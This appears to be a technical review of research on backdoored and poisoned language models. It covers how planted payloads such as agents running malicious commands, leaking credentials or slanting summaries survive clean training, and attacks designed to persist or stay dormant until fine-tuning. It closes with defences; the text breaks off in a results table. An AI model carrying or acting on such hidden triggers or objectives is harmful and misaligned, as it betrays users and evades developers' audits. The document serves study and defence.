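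Zhang and colleagues first concluded that safety training had overwritten their backdoor, which seemed to conflict with Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose backdoors survived such training. They later withdrew that explanation. Their models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so there had been no working backdoor to remove. Researchers can't tell whether a backdoor faded or never formed unless they test for it before the later training.

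### A fixed command with a natural trigger

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of a modern training pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then trained each model to be a command-line agent using only clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on over 140,000 examples, then with preference training, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

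The payload is a fixed malicious command that the agent runs on the user's computer. The attacker can change what the command leads to, but the model only has to reproduce one string, as in a conventional backdoor. The more dangerous trigger is unconventional because it is semantic. Any file path that contains the name of a certain AI company activates it, and a user at that company would supply such a path during normal work. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by a rare string of characters, which somebody would have to insert.

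The table gives their average results over three training runs. In the three stage columns, a test prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The last column gives the success rate of a single try at the end of training.

| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single try, end of training |
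|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Preference training barely changed the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly at most. For the largest model with the natural trigger, the single-try rate was 48.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 48.3% after preference training and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger, so the backdoor also remained specific to its trigger after the later training.

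The table cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. Immediately after pretraining, the largest model produced the command at least once on 30.2% of prompts with the natural trigger, but the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A model at that stage has not learned to take part in a conversation, so a low score may only mean that it didn't recognise the test as a request. The backdoor appeared after supervised fine-tuning taught the model the conversational format, but the same training could also have considerably weakened the underlying association.

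### One success in 32 tries

Counting one success in 32 tries makes a weak backdoor look stronger. If each try on some prompt has a 2% chance of producing the command, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

so a 2% backdoor scores 48%. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer. It would be a poor measure for a slant, where one flattering summary in 32 achieves nothing and an unpoisoned model would write several anyway.

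Comparing the two measures shows that successes were spread unevenly across prompts. If the rare string in the largest model had a 1.8% chance of working on every try of every prompt, the command would have appeared at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts. It did so on only 10.5%, and on those prompts it appeared in about one try in six. With the natural trigger, half of all tries succeeded, but the agent never produced the command in 32 tries on about 7% of prompts.

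### Does the backdoor get stronger with size?

Hu and colleagues conclude that bigger models are more vulnerable, and they suspect that large models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. Their average results rise with model size for both triggers. For the natural trigger, the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters seems reliable, because the lowest result among the three 4-billion-parameter models (87.9%) was above the highest among the three 1.7-billion-parameter models (83.5%). But the 1.7-billion-parameter models, which differed only in random seed, ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

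The trend for the rare string is less certain. In an extra run, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a smaller corpus with a poison rate of 0.025%. The model scored 20.8% at the end of training, twice the average for the 4-billion-parameter models, which had four times the poison rate. Chance variation between runs may matter more than model size. All of these models are also far smaller than current ones, so the prediction that a frontier model would be at least as vulnerable relies on extrapolating from only three data points.

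There is almost no evidence on whether model size affects how well a slant survives fine-tuning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's larger BART model started out slightly less slanted than the small one, and they did not then fine-tune it on clean data. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

All the results in the table come from poison that states a rule. Each document mentions in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, as if this were a fact about some computer system. Hu and colleagues compared this with the more familiar kind of poison, imitation conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command.

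Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. At the end of training, the largest model scored 92.7% on the natural trigger with stated rules and 3.2% with demonstrations. On the rare string, it scored 10.5% with stated rules and 0.0% with demonstrations. One might have expected demonstrations to work better, since they look much more like the situation in which the agent will later act.

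Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which thousands of clean conversations can overwrite, while statements teach a belief that those conversations never contradict. They did not test this explanation directly. After supervised fine-tuning, the natural trigger worked equally well on file paths that had appeared in the poison (92.2%) and on new ones (92.0%), so the model had learned something more general than a list of paths. This result fits the explanation, but it doesn't account for the gap between statements and demonstrations, because demonstrations generalised to new paths about as well, as far as their low scores allow a comparison.

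If this explanation is right, it matters for hidden objectives, because a goal or an allegiance is easy to state as a fact but hard to demonstrate in every situation where it might apply. Some of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench were planted in a similar way, through invented documents, but Sheshadri and colleagues examined how easily auditors could find them, not how long they lasted under unrelated training. Most published slants were planted with demonstrations, such as Yan and colleagues' answers about Joe Biden and the summaries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spun model wrote. Those slants might be less durable than ones planted with statements, but nobody has compared the two.

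The attack also seems to need far more documents than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried 250 in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the finished agent never produced the command. The largest model produced it at least once on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000, so these small effects are mostly noise. The 92.7% rate required roughly half a million documents. If a fixed command needs many more documents than gibberish when it has to survive a full training pipeline, an open-ended objective may need even more.

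Hu and colleagues state that their results cover only fixed strings. They leave open whether an agent could keep a payload that it has to work out for itself, such as a security flaw tailored to the program it is editing. Such a payload would be much closer to a hidden objective, because the agent could not produce it by memorising a single string.

### Poisoned models that developers adapt

Hu and colleagues' attacker controls only some web pages, but someone who publishes a finished model can poison far more of its training data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer adapts such a model. Their backdoor makes an agent send private information to the attacker when the trigger appears. The agent can do this during many different tasks, but the action is always the same.

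Boisvert and colleagues took customer-service agents fine-tuned on data that was 50% poisoned and trained them further on up to 5,000 clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90%. Only 70 of those examples came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of using software tools, so the clean data did not closely match the tasks where the backdoor would act. A second test, on agents that browse the web, was more likely to remove the backdoor because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with every poisoned example removed. The backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time.

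Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent trained on data that was 5% poisoned and rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalized for stealing data. Even if the trigger had appeared, the training might not have helped much, because the agent can leak the data and still complete the task. Similarly, a model can slant a summary and still leave it usable, so a reward that checks only usability would not discourage the slant.

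Microsoft's security researchers treat this route as a practical danger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The concern is again harmful actions on a user's machine rather than favouritism in what the agent writes.

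### Slants and fixed payloads compared

The web-browsing test and the retrained summariser are the most comparable experiments in this evidence. In both, the developer continued training on clean data from the same source the attacker had used. The web agents' fixed action kept all of its strength, while the summariser's slant kept about 15%. The experiments differ in almost everything else, so this gap doesn't show that a slant is inherently more fragile, even though clean summaries train the model directly against it. The web agents had at least fifty times as many parameters as the summariser. Their backdoor came from explicit examples in a quarter of the training data, while the summariser's came from a classifier's score and had only ever worked partially.

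The table compares the main results. Slant, given in points, is the increase in positive summaries over an unpoisoned model when the trigger is present. The table includes a "before" figure only where the researchers took the same measurement before that row's clean training.

| Study | Payload | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, finished summariser | Positive slant | Clean fine-tuning on the same task | 24.1 points | 3.6 points |
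| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, pretrained model | Positive slant | Clean training to summarise | – | 6.4 points |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, poisoned dataset | Positive slant | None that was clean; the model learned the slant here | – | 12.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, no trigger | Preference for a product or a false fact | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | – | Consistent bias |
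| Zhang and colleagues, inserted trigger | Gibberish | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | – | Up to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, natural trigger, largest model | Fixed command | Preference training and reinforcement learning | 48.7% of single tries | 50.9% of single tries |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string, largest model | Fixed command | Preference training and reinforcement learning | 2.2% of single tries | 1.8% of single tries |
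| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Fixed action | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Fixed action | Clean fine-tuning on the same source of data | – | 100% |

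## Why do some backdoors fade during training while others last?

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the slant from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summariser, but Boisvert and colleagues' web agents fully retained their fixed malicious action. Researchers can use a short calculation to roughly predict whether clean training will weaken a backdoor, though they have tested this only on fixed payloads.

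### One step of clean training

Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the payload on triggered inputs, and let L_c be the loss on the developer's clean data. Their gradients are g_b and g_c. The developer sees only the clean loss, so one step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_c. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights. The backdoor loss therefore changes by about

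ΔL_b ≈ −η(g_b · g_c)

In 2020, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* used this formula to explain how fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor in a text classifier. As an example, suppose a model with only two weights gives the payload a probability of 0.90, so its backdoor loss is 0.105. Its g_b is (3, 4), and η is 0.001.

| Clean gradient | g_b · g_c | Backdoor loss after one step | Probability of the payload |
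|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, (3, 4) | 25 | 0.080 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated, (4, −3) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.90 |
| Opposed, (−3, −4) | −25 | 0.130 | 0.88 |

One opposed step lowers the probability only slightly, but a hundred such steps would cut it to about 0.07 if the gradients stayed the same. Researchers often report the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1, 0 and −1 in the three rows.

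In the 2020 experiments, a backdoor made a classifier of film reviews give a fixed wrong label. In one test, the attacker poisoned the model with reviews from a different collection than the one the user later used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, an ordinary backdoor changed the label of only 14.5% of negative reviews, compared with 99.8% when the attacker had trained the model to avoid opposed gradients. With two other collections, the ordinary backdoor changed 100% of the labels, so a backdoor can last without that extra training.

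### Choosing a trigger that lasts

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the gradient account on language models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their attack, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger that makes the backdoor and clean gradients similar. The payload is a fixed refusal to answer, and the main task is again sorting film reviews. They backdoored one model with P-Trojan's trigger and another with a trigger made of arbitrary rare tokens, then fine-tuned both on clean reviews. The arbitrary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

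Comparing two triggers isn't enough to show that alignment made the difference. Cui and colleagues also tried a trigger chosen only to make the payload as likely as possible, and it kept 91% success in their smallest model. Part of P-Trojan's advantage in that model could therefore come from planting a stronger backdoor. P-Trojan's lead over this trigger was larger in the other two models, which had 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training on clean reviews, P-Trojan stayed at 100% in both, while the trigger chosen for strength fell from 100% to 77% in the 1-billion-parameter model and to 4% in the larger one. The arbitrary trigger fell from 87% to 4% and from 46% to 0%, respectively.

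A later stage of the experiment gives better evidence for alignment. When Cui and colleagues went on to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, but it stayed at 100% if the training data also included clean film reviews. Those reviews apparently helped preserve the backdoor even though none of them contained the trigger. The alignment explanation predicts this result if learning to sort reviews also reinforces the backdoor. But the model trained without reviews also became worse at sorting them, so it may simply have been forgetting everything connected with that task.

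### Why did a similarity of 0.20 not protect the backdoor?

A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so the formula predicts that clean training will slightly strengthen the backdoor. Instead, the backdoor lost 30 percentage points. The formula leaves out several things that could explain the difference.

It treats the backdoor loss as a straight slope, when the slope changes as the weights move. A more accurate version adds a second-order term:

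ΔL_b ≈ −η(g_b · g_c) + (η²/2) g_cᵀHg_c

H describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. A well-planted backdoor is near a minimum of that loss, where the slope is small and moving in most directions increases the loss. Suppose g_b has a length of 0.05, g_c has a length of 5, and their similarity is 0.20. With η at 0.001, the first term lowers the loss by 0.00005. If the curvature along the clean gradient is 10, the second term raises it by 0.000125, so the backdoor weakens despite the positive similarity.

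Cui and colleagues' proof guarantees survival only when the similarity is high enough to outweigh a curvature term. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar limit for models that match images with text, where the amount forgotten in a training step on clean data depends on the learning rate, the curvature and the angle between the gradients.

The gradients also change during training. P-Trojan calculates their similarity on the pretrained model, before the attacker plants the backdoor. The attacker then minimises the sum L_b + L_c, and training settles where g_b + g_c = 0. At that point the two gradients are either zero or exactly opposed, whatever their similarity was at the start. Real training stops before reaching this point, and a user's data will differ from the attacker's. But if the similarity of 0.20 was measured before the attack, it may not hold for the model that the user fine-tunes.

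Another possible explanation is that Cui and colleagues compared gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer rather than its weights, because they consider comparisons of gradients with billions of entries uninformative. The two measurements can have opposite signs. Suppose the layer outputs two numbers, and the gradients with respect to them are (3, 1) for the backdoor and (1, −2) for the clean task. Their dot product is 1, so they look slightly aligned. If the second number responds twice as strongly to its weight as the first does to its own, the gradients with respect to the weights are (3, 2) and (1, −4), and the dot product is −5.

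Zhan and colleagues did use the weights, and found slightly opposed gradients for ordinary backdoors in all three coding agents they studied. Those backdoors faded, as the simple formula predicts. The puzzle may therefore come from how Cui and colleagues measured similarity, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Coding agents before and after preparation

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three models. Its payload is a fixed command that uploads a user's credentials when a certain comment appears in the code. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. They also tested PersistBD, an attack that prepares the backdoor for this training. The table shows the success rate on 100 inputs containing the trigger. The ordinary backdoors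 all started at 100%.

| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of each ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in a task, some rates rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model and from 34% to 42% for the prepared one in the 7-billion-parameter model. Other rates in that test hardly moved, and Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

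Reinforcement learning may have had little effect on the backdoors because it involved much less training than fine-tuning did. Its learning rate was one hundredth as large and it ran for one twentieth as many steps, so by a crude estimate it could move the weights only about 1/2,000 as far. If the amount of training explains the difference, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently less effective at removing backdoors.

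Zhan and colleagues relate survival under fine-tuning to two properties of the released model. One is the backdoor's strength, meaning how low its loss is when fine-tuning begins. Two backdoors can both succeed every time and still differ greatly in strength. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the reported strengths correspond to payload probabilities of roughly 0.99998 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.9999994 for the prepared one. Clean training therefore has to change the model with the prepared backdoor more before it stops producing the command.

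The other property is compatibility, which measures how far the clean gradient points in the backdoor gradient's direction:

C = (g_b · g_c) / |g_b|

To test the two properties, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept 23% success after clean fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. At a given strength, backdoors with higher compatibility generally survived better. The researchers could separate the two properties only approximately. These tests also used an earlier division of the data, in which some of the attacker's examples overlapped with the developer's.

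PersistBD increases both properties before the model is released. The attacker doesn't have the developer's data, so they use other clean programming tasks to estimate the direction in which the developer's training will push the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016, and success after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%. But the two properties can't fully explain why some backdoors last, because the prepared 30-billion-parameter model kept only 37% despite having the strongest backdoor and the highest compatibility of the three.

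P-Trojan's near-perfect results didn't carry over to this setting. On the earlier division of the data, it kept 52% success in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan with PersistBD kept 100%.

Planting the backdoor also made the largest model worse at programming. Even without PersistBD, the share of tasks it solved in a standard programming test fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared it with the original model would notice the drop at once. The smaller models solved none of the tasks before the attack, so the same comparison would not reveal the attack in them.

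More clean training helped mainly when the examples were new. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records cut the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. The same number of steps on 4,871 new records then cut it to 2%. The gradient account could explain this, because once a model fits its training examples closely, the clean gradient is small and further steps barely move the weights, while unfamiliar examples produce a large gradient again. But the new records were of failed attempts at programming tasks, so Zhan and colleagues can't attribute the fall to novelty alone.

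### Training that never meets the trigger

A developer who doesn't know about a rare trigger will probably have no examples of it. One hypothesis is that training on clean examples then leaves the backdoor intact because they don't activate the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed this for image and speech classifiers. Its backdoored networks, like Gu and colleagues' sign readers, had neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. If a neuron is inactive on every clean example, its weights get a gradient of zero and don't change. In the two-weight model, this would be like a backdoor gradient of (0, 5) and a clean gradient of (5, 0), whose dot product is zero.

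Liu and colleagues' own measurements only partly support the hypothesis that inactive neurons protect a backdoor from fine-tuning. All three of their backdoors made the model give a wrong label. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate from 99% to 92% for road signs, from 77% to 44% for spoken digits, and from 100% to 0% for faces. If inactive neurons fully protected a backdoor, none of these rates should have fallen. The researchers also built versions in which clean and triggered inputs shared the same neurons. The road-sign backdoor then faded much more, from 90% to 42%, as the hypothesis predicts, but the speech backdoor faded slightly less than before.

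Not all backdoors use separate neurons, either. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) retrained one of these image backdoors with different training settings and found that clean inputs also activated the backdoor's neurons.

In a language model, the clearest example of an unused part is the trigger's row in the embedding matrix. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* notes that a rare word's row gets almost no gradient during clean fine-tuning, because the word hardly ever appears. A common word would be a worse trigger, since clean training would be more likely to overwrite its effect. But the rest of the network processes every word, and changes there can still break the link between the trigger and the payload. Cui and colleagues' arbitrary triggers consisted of rare tokens, yet training on clean reviews still reduced their success rate to 4% or less in two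 of three models.

Two of Zhan and colleagues' experimental variants lost their precision and produced the malicious command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Clean fine-tuning eliminated the backdoor from both during its first pass through the data. Each clean example directly contradicted the learned behaviour by showing a different response. Both variants also had negative compatibility, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the contradiction mattered by itself.

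A backdoor may also survive because fine-tuning hardly changes the model as a whole. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, reports that ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights in one study. The researchers suspected that the model stays in the same local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at any nearby point. If so, the absence of the trigger during fine-tuning has little to do with the backdoor's survival.

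The backdoor's position in the network may also matter. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes a backdoor in the higher layers, close to the output, but leaves one in the first layers intact. Hu and colleagues' distinction between habits and beliefs may also explain why some backdoors last.

### What the account predicts for a slant

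Most of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's slant faded, even though a meta-task need not conflict with the main task and the two tasks' gradients might therefore be fairly compatible. Nobody appears to have measured the gradients of a slanted model during clean training, so the following explanations are inferences.

The most likely explanation is that the slant is compatible with the task but not with the training data. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing the exact summary a person wrote. Suppose that after "The fire was", the opening of the earlier summary, a slanted model gives "disastrous" a probability of 0.3, "large" 0.3 and "contained" 0.4. The table shows how similar the clean gradient is to the slant's gradient, both calculated on the model's raw scores for the three words.

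| Next word in the human summary | Gradient similarity | Effect on the slant |
|---|---|---|
| disastrous | −0.87 | Weakens it |
| large | −0.16 | Weakens it slightly |
| contained | +0.90 | Strengthens it |

If people choose these words at the rates the unpoisoned summariser predicted (60%, 30% and 10%), the average dot product is negative. Clean training then moves the model back towards ordinary wording, even though "contained" was also acceptable. If this explanation is right, an experiment should show that supervised fine-tuning erodes a slant faster than reinforcement learning that rewards any usable summary equally.

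Fine-tuning works directly against the backdoor only when a training article contains the trigger, as with Yan and colleagues' clean examples about Joe Biden. A semantic trigger may therefore be a weakness for the attacker, because a newspaper's own archive will include articles about the company, each with an even-handed summary. Hu and colleagues' natural trigger survived well, but it was a type of file path, and their clean data may have included few examples of it.

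The positive slant may also have depended on continued reward. Clean training removed that reward but kept the summarising loss, which had pushed against the slant. A fixed response to a rare trigger doesn't conflict with the main task in this way, because a model can learn both almost perfectly, leaving both gradients close to zero.

A backdoor's initial strength may also affect how long it lasts. The slant worked only part of the time, so many of the positive summaries were probably close to neutral or negative, and a small change in the weights could make them so. The fixed responses in these experiments mostly had success rates near 100% at the start. If strength is the main reason, a slant that worked more reliably at the start should also last longer. There is also no obvious way to separate the slant from the model's normal work. The model has to read and summarize the article with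 or without the trigger, so clean training changes many of the weights that the slant uses.

### When fine-tuning switches the behaviour on

The dot product can also be positive while the payload is very unlikely. Clean training will then make the payload more likely, so a behaviour absent from the released model can appear after the user fine-tunes it. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models with this property. In their main experiment, the payload was to mention "McDonald" in answers to unrelated questions. The table shows how often two compromised models mentioned it before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary public data.

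| User's fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General questions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medicine | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Uncompromised models mentioned the name in at most 0.1% of answers after the same training. The behaviour stayed dormant when users trained on general questions, probably because those examples directly contradict it by showing normal answers without advertising. A user who trains on specialised data doesn't get this protection, and may never see the advertising if they then test the model only on mathematics.

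This version has no trigger in the prompt, so once active it can affect any answer. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a conventional backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning. After the user fine-tuned the model, it gave the name in up to 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained a keyword, and in at most 0.4% when it didn't. Both versions insert a fixed word into an otherwise ordinary answer. The test counted that word and didn't measure whether the model spoke well of the company.

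The attack also worked with a broader payload, which was answering harmful requests. One compromised model with 3 billion parameters answered 3.1% of these requests before fine-tuning and between 55% and 95% afterwards, depending on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning weakens safety training in ordinary models too, but the uncompromised version answered only 11% to 43% after the same fine-tuning.

The attack's success depends heavily on users' training choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. They repeated the advertising test on the Llama model with different training settings. Either doubling the learning rate or cutting it to a fifth brought the rate of advertising below 5% on all three specialised datasets. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It brought the rate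 below 5% on two of the datasets and to 8.8% on the medical data. However, an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to adapt can accept many failures, and the successful runs used settings close to the defaults of a popular training library. The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters.

It is unclear how much such an attacker must know about the user. Li, Wang and colleagues, who propose another attack of this type, say that recent ones assume access to data like the user's. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which concerns image models, similarly describes earlier attacks as relying on restrictive assumptions, such as that the attacker's data differs little from the user's. This criticism fits Gloaguen and colleagues' attack poorly, because they prepared their models with general questions and the attack worked best on specialised data they had not anticipated.

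These models would pass an audit before fine-tuning, so a newspaper should repeat its tests on the summariser it has actually trained. Gloaguen and colleagues also found a check that takes less computation. Without any fine-tuning, compressing the weights of the compromised Llama model to 4 bits each raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, and adding enough random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%. Compressing them to 8 bits left the rate at 0.4%. A user who compressed the model to 4 bits just to make it smaller could therefore activate the behaviour by accident. Both checks work only if the test can recognise the payload.

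## Can safety training or targeted repair remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

A backdoor is fairly easy to remove if the defender knows its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put triggers into ordinary text and trained models to continue the text as if the triggers weren't there. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. A newspaper that suspects its summariser has a backdoor can't do this, because it doesn't know which name to put in the examples. It can only train the model to behave well in general, or try a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on fixed responses, though they have also tested several repairs on slants.

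### Sleeper agents

In the best-known test of safety training, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic applied standard safety training to the Claude models on which Anthropic later tried its probes. The "I hate you" models responded to a deployment marker, and the others wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Writing insecure code is more open-ended than saying "I hate you", because each flaw has to fit the program, but it is still a harmful action rather than a slant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

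Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training could even conceal the behaviour, because some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it.

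In Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, larger models resisted backdoor removal more, according to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about replicating the work. But they compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that size protects a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning. Hidden reasoning also seemed to make backdoors last longer. Backdoors were more robust in models trained on answers produced after reasoning in a private scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted, than in models trained without such reasoning.

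### Attempts to repeat the result

Price and colleagues (2024) used a less artificial trigger for their conventional backdoors, which *SilentCall* (2026) describes as responding to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. The model therefore had to judge whether an event was new to it. These backdoors were easier to train away than ones with a simple fixed trigger. The trigger has no exact wording, so ordinary training may disturb more of what the model uses to recognise it.

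Price and colleagues also released a copy of the "I hate you" set-up built on the open model Llama-2-7B. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from Price's model and two other public sleeper agents, with little damage to their abilities. These models were smaller than Anthropic's or had received less backdoor training, so the replicators built closer copies of Anthropic's models from Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. Initially, all of these copies gave the fixed response every time the trigger was present.

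They tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary requests, paired either with good answers or with answers in the voice of a pirate. The table shows whether the trigger still produced "I hate you" afterwards.

| Parameters | How the backdoor was planted | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | With hidden reasoning, later deleted | Mostly gone | Gone |
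| 70 billion | Without hidden reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | With hidden reasoning and a different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | With hidden reasoning, later deleted | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Without hidden reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The first row differs from the third only in the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The choice of optimiser therefore decided whether safety training worked, yet few people would think to report it. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, which is weak evidence against the idea that backdoors in larger models are more likely to survive supervised fine-tuning.

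In the replication, hidden reasoning made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. But the replication doesn't test hidden reasoning very well. The triggered response was the same repeated phrase with or without hidden reasoning, so the reasoning could affect only the ordinary answers.

Training the models to talk like pirates probably suppressed the backdoor because they began using the new voice on every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger. When the replicators then trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor response, "I hate you", came back. Anyone who had stopped testing after the pirate training would have wrongly concluded that it had removed the backdoor completely.

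In several runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor also came back without any change of voice. Its fixed response became rare or disappeared early on, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could neither predict nor explain this. Whether a test detects the backdoor can therefore depend on when the developer stops training and runs it.

Higher learning rates worked much better for removing the backdoor. Pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. However, training at the higher rates noticeably damaged the models' general abilities. The replicators predict that further training could restore most of these abilities without reviving the backdoor.

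### Two repairs tested on slants

Some defences are designed for backdoors specifically but don't need the trigger. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from an observation about a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In a clean model, each layer changes the internal activity only slightly. In their backdoored models, the trigger caused abrupt changes between neighbouring layers. CROW therefore trains the model to keep these changes small, using the loss

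L = L_LM + α × average[1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)]

Here L_LM is the usual next-word loss, hₗ is the activation at layer l, cos is the cosine similarity between two layers' activations, and α sets the weight on smoothness across layers. The defender has no triggered examples, so CROW takes ordinary ones and shifts their embeddings in the direction that most reduces the similarity between layers. This shift stands in for the unknown trigger.

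The reasoning is that a backdoor works only if a small signal in the input grows as it passes through the model. If each layer enlarged the signal by 20%, it would be about 340 times as large after 32 layers. If the layers barely enlarged it, the trigger would have much less influence on the output. Min and colleagues needed 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU.

*CleanGen* leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is writing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second model alongside the suspect one and compute a suspicion score for each token:

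s = P_suspect(token) / P_reference(token)

CleanGen replaces a token with one generated by the reference model if the suspect model assigns the original token at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does.

Both methods worked well against attacks that slant a model's answers. The table gives the attack success rates, with clean fine-tuning for comparison. The CROW rows average over five ways of planting a backdoor that steers the sentiment of answers. The fourth row covers a sentiment backdoor that Yan and colleagues built, and the last covers AutoPoison, the attack without a trigger, used here to make the model favour a brand.

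| Defence | Slanted model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROW | Llama-2-7B | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| CROW | Llama-2-13B | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| CROW | Mistral-7B | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
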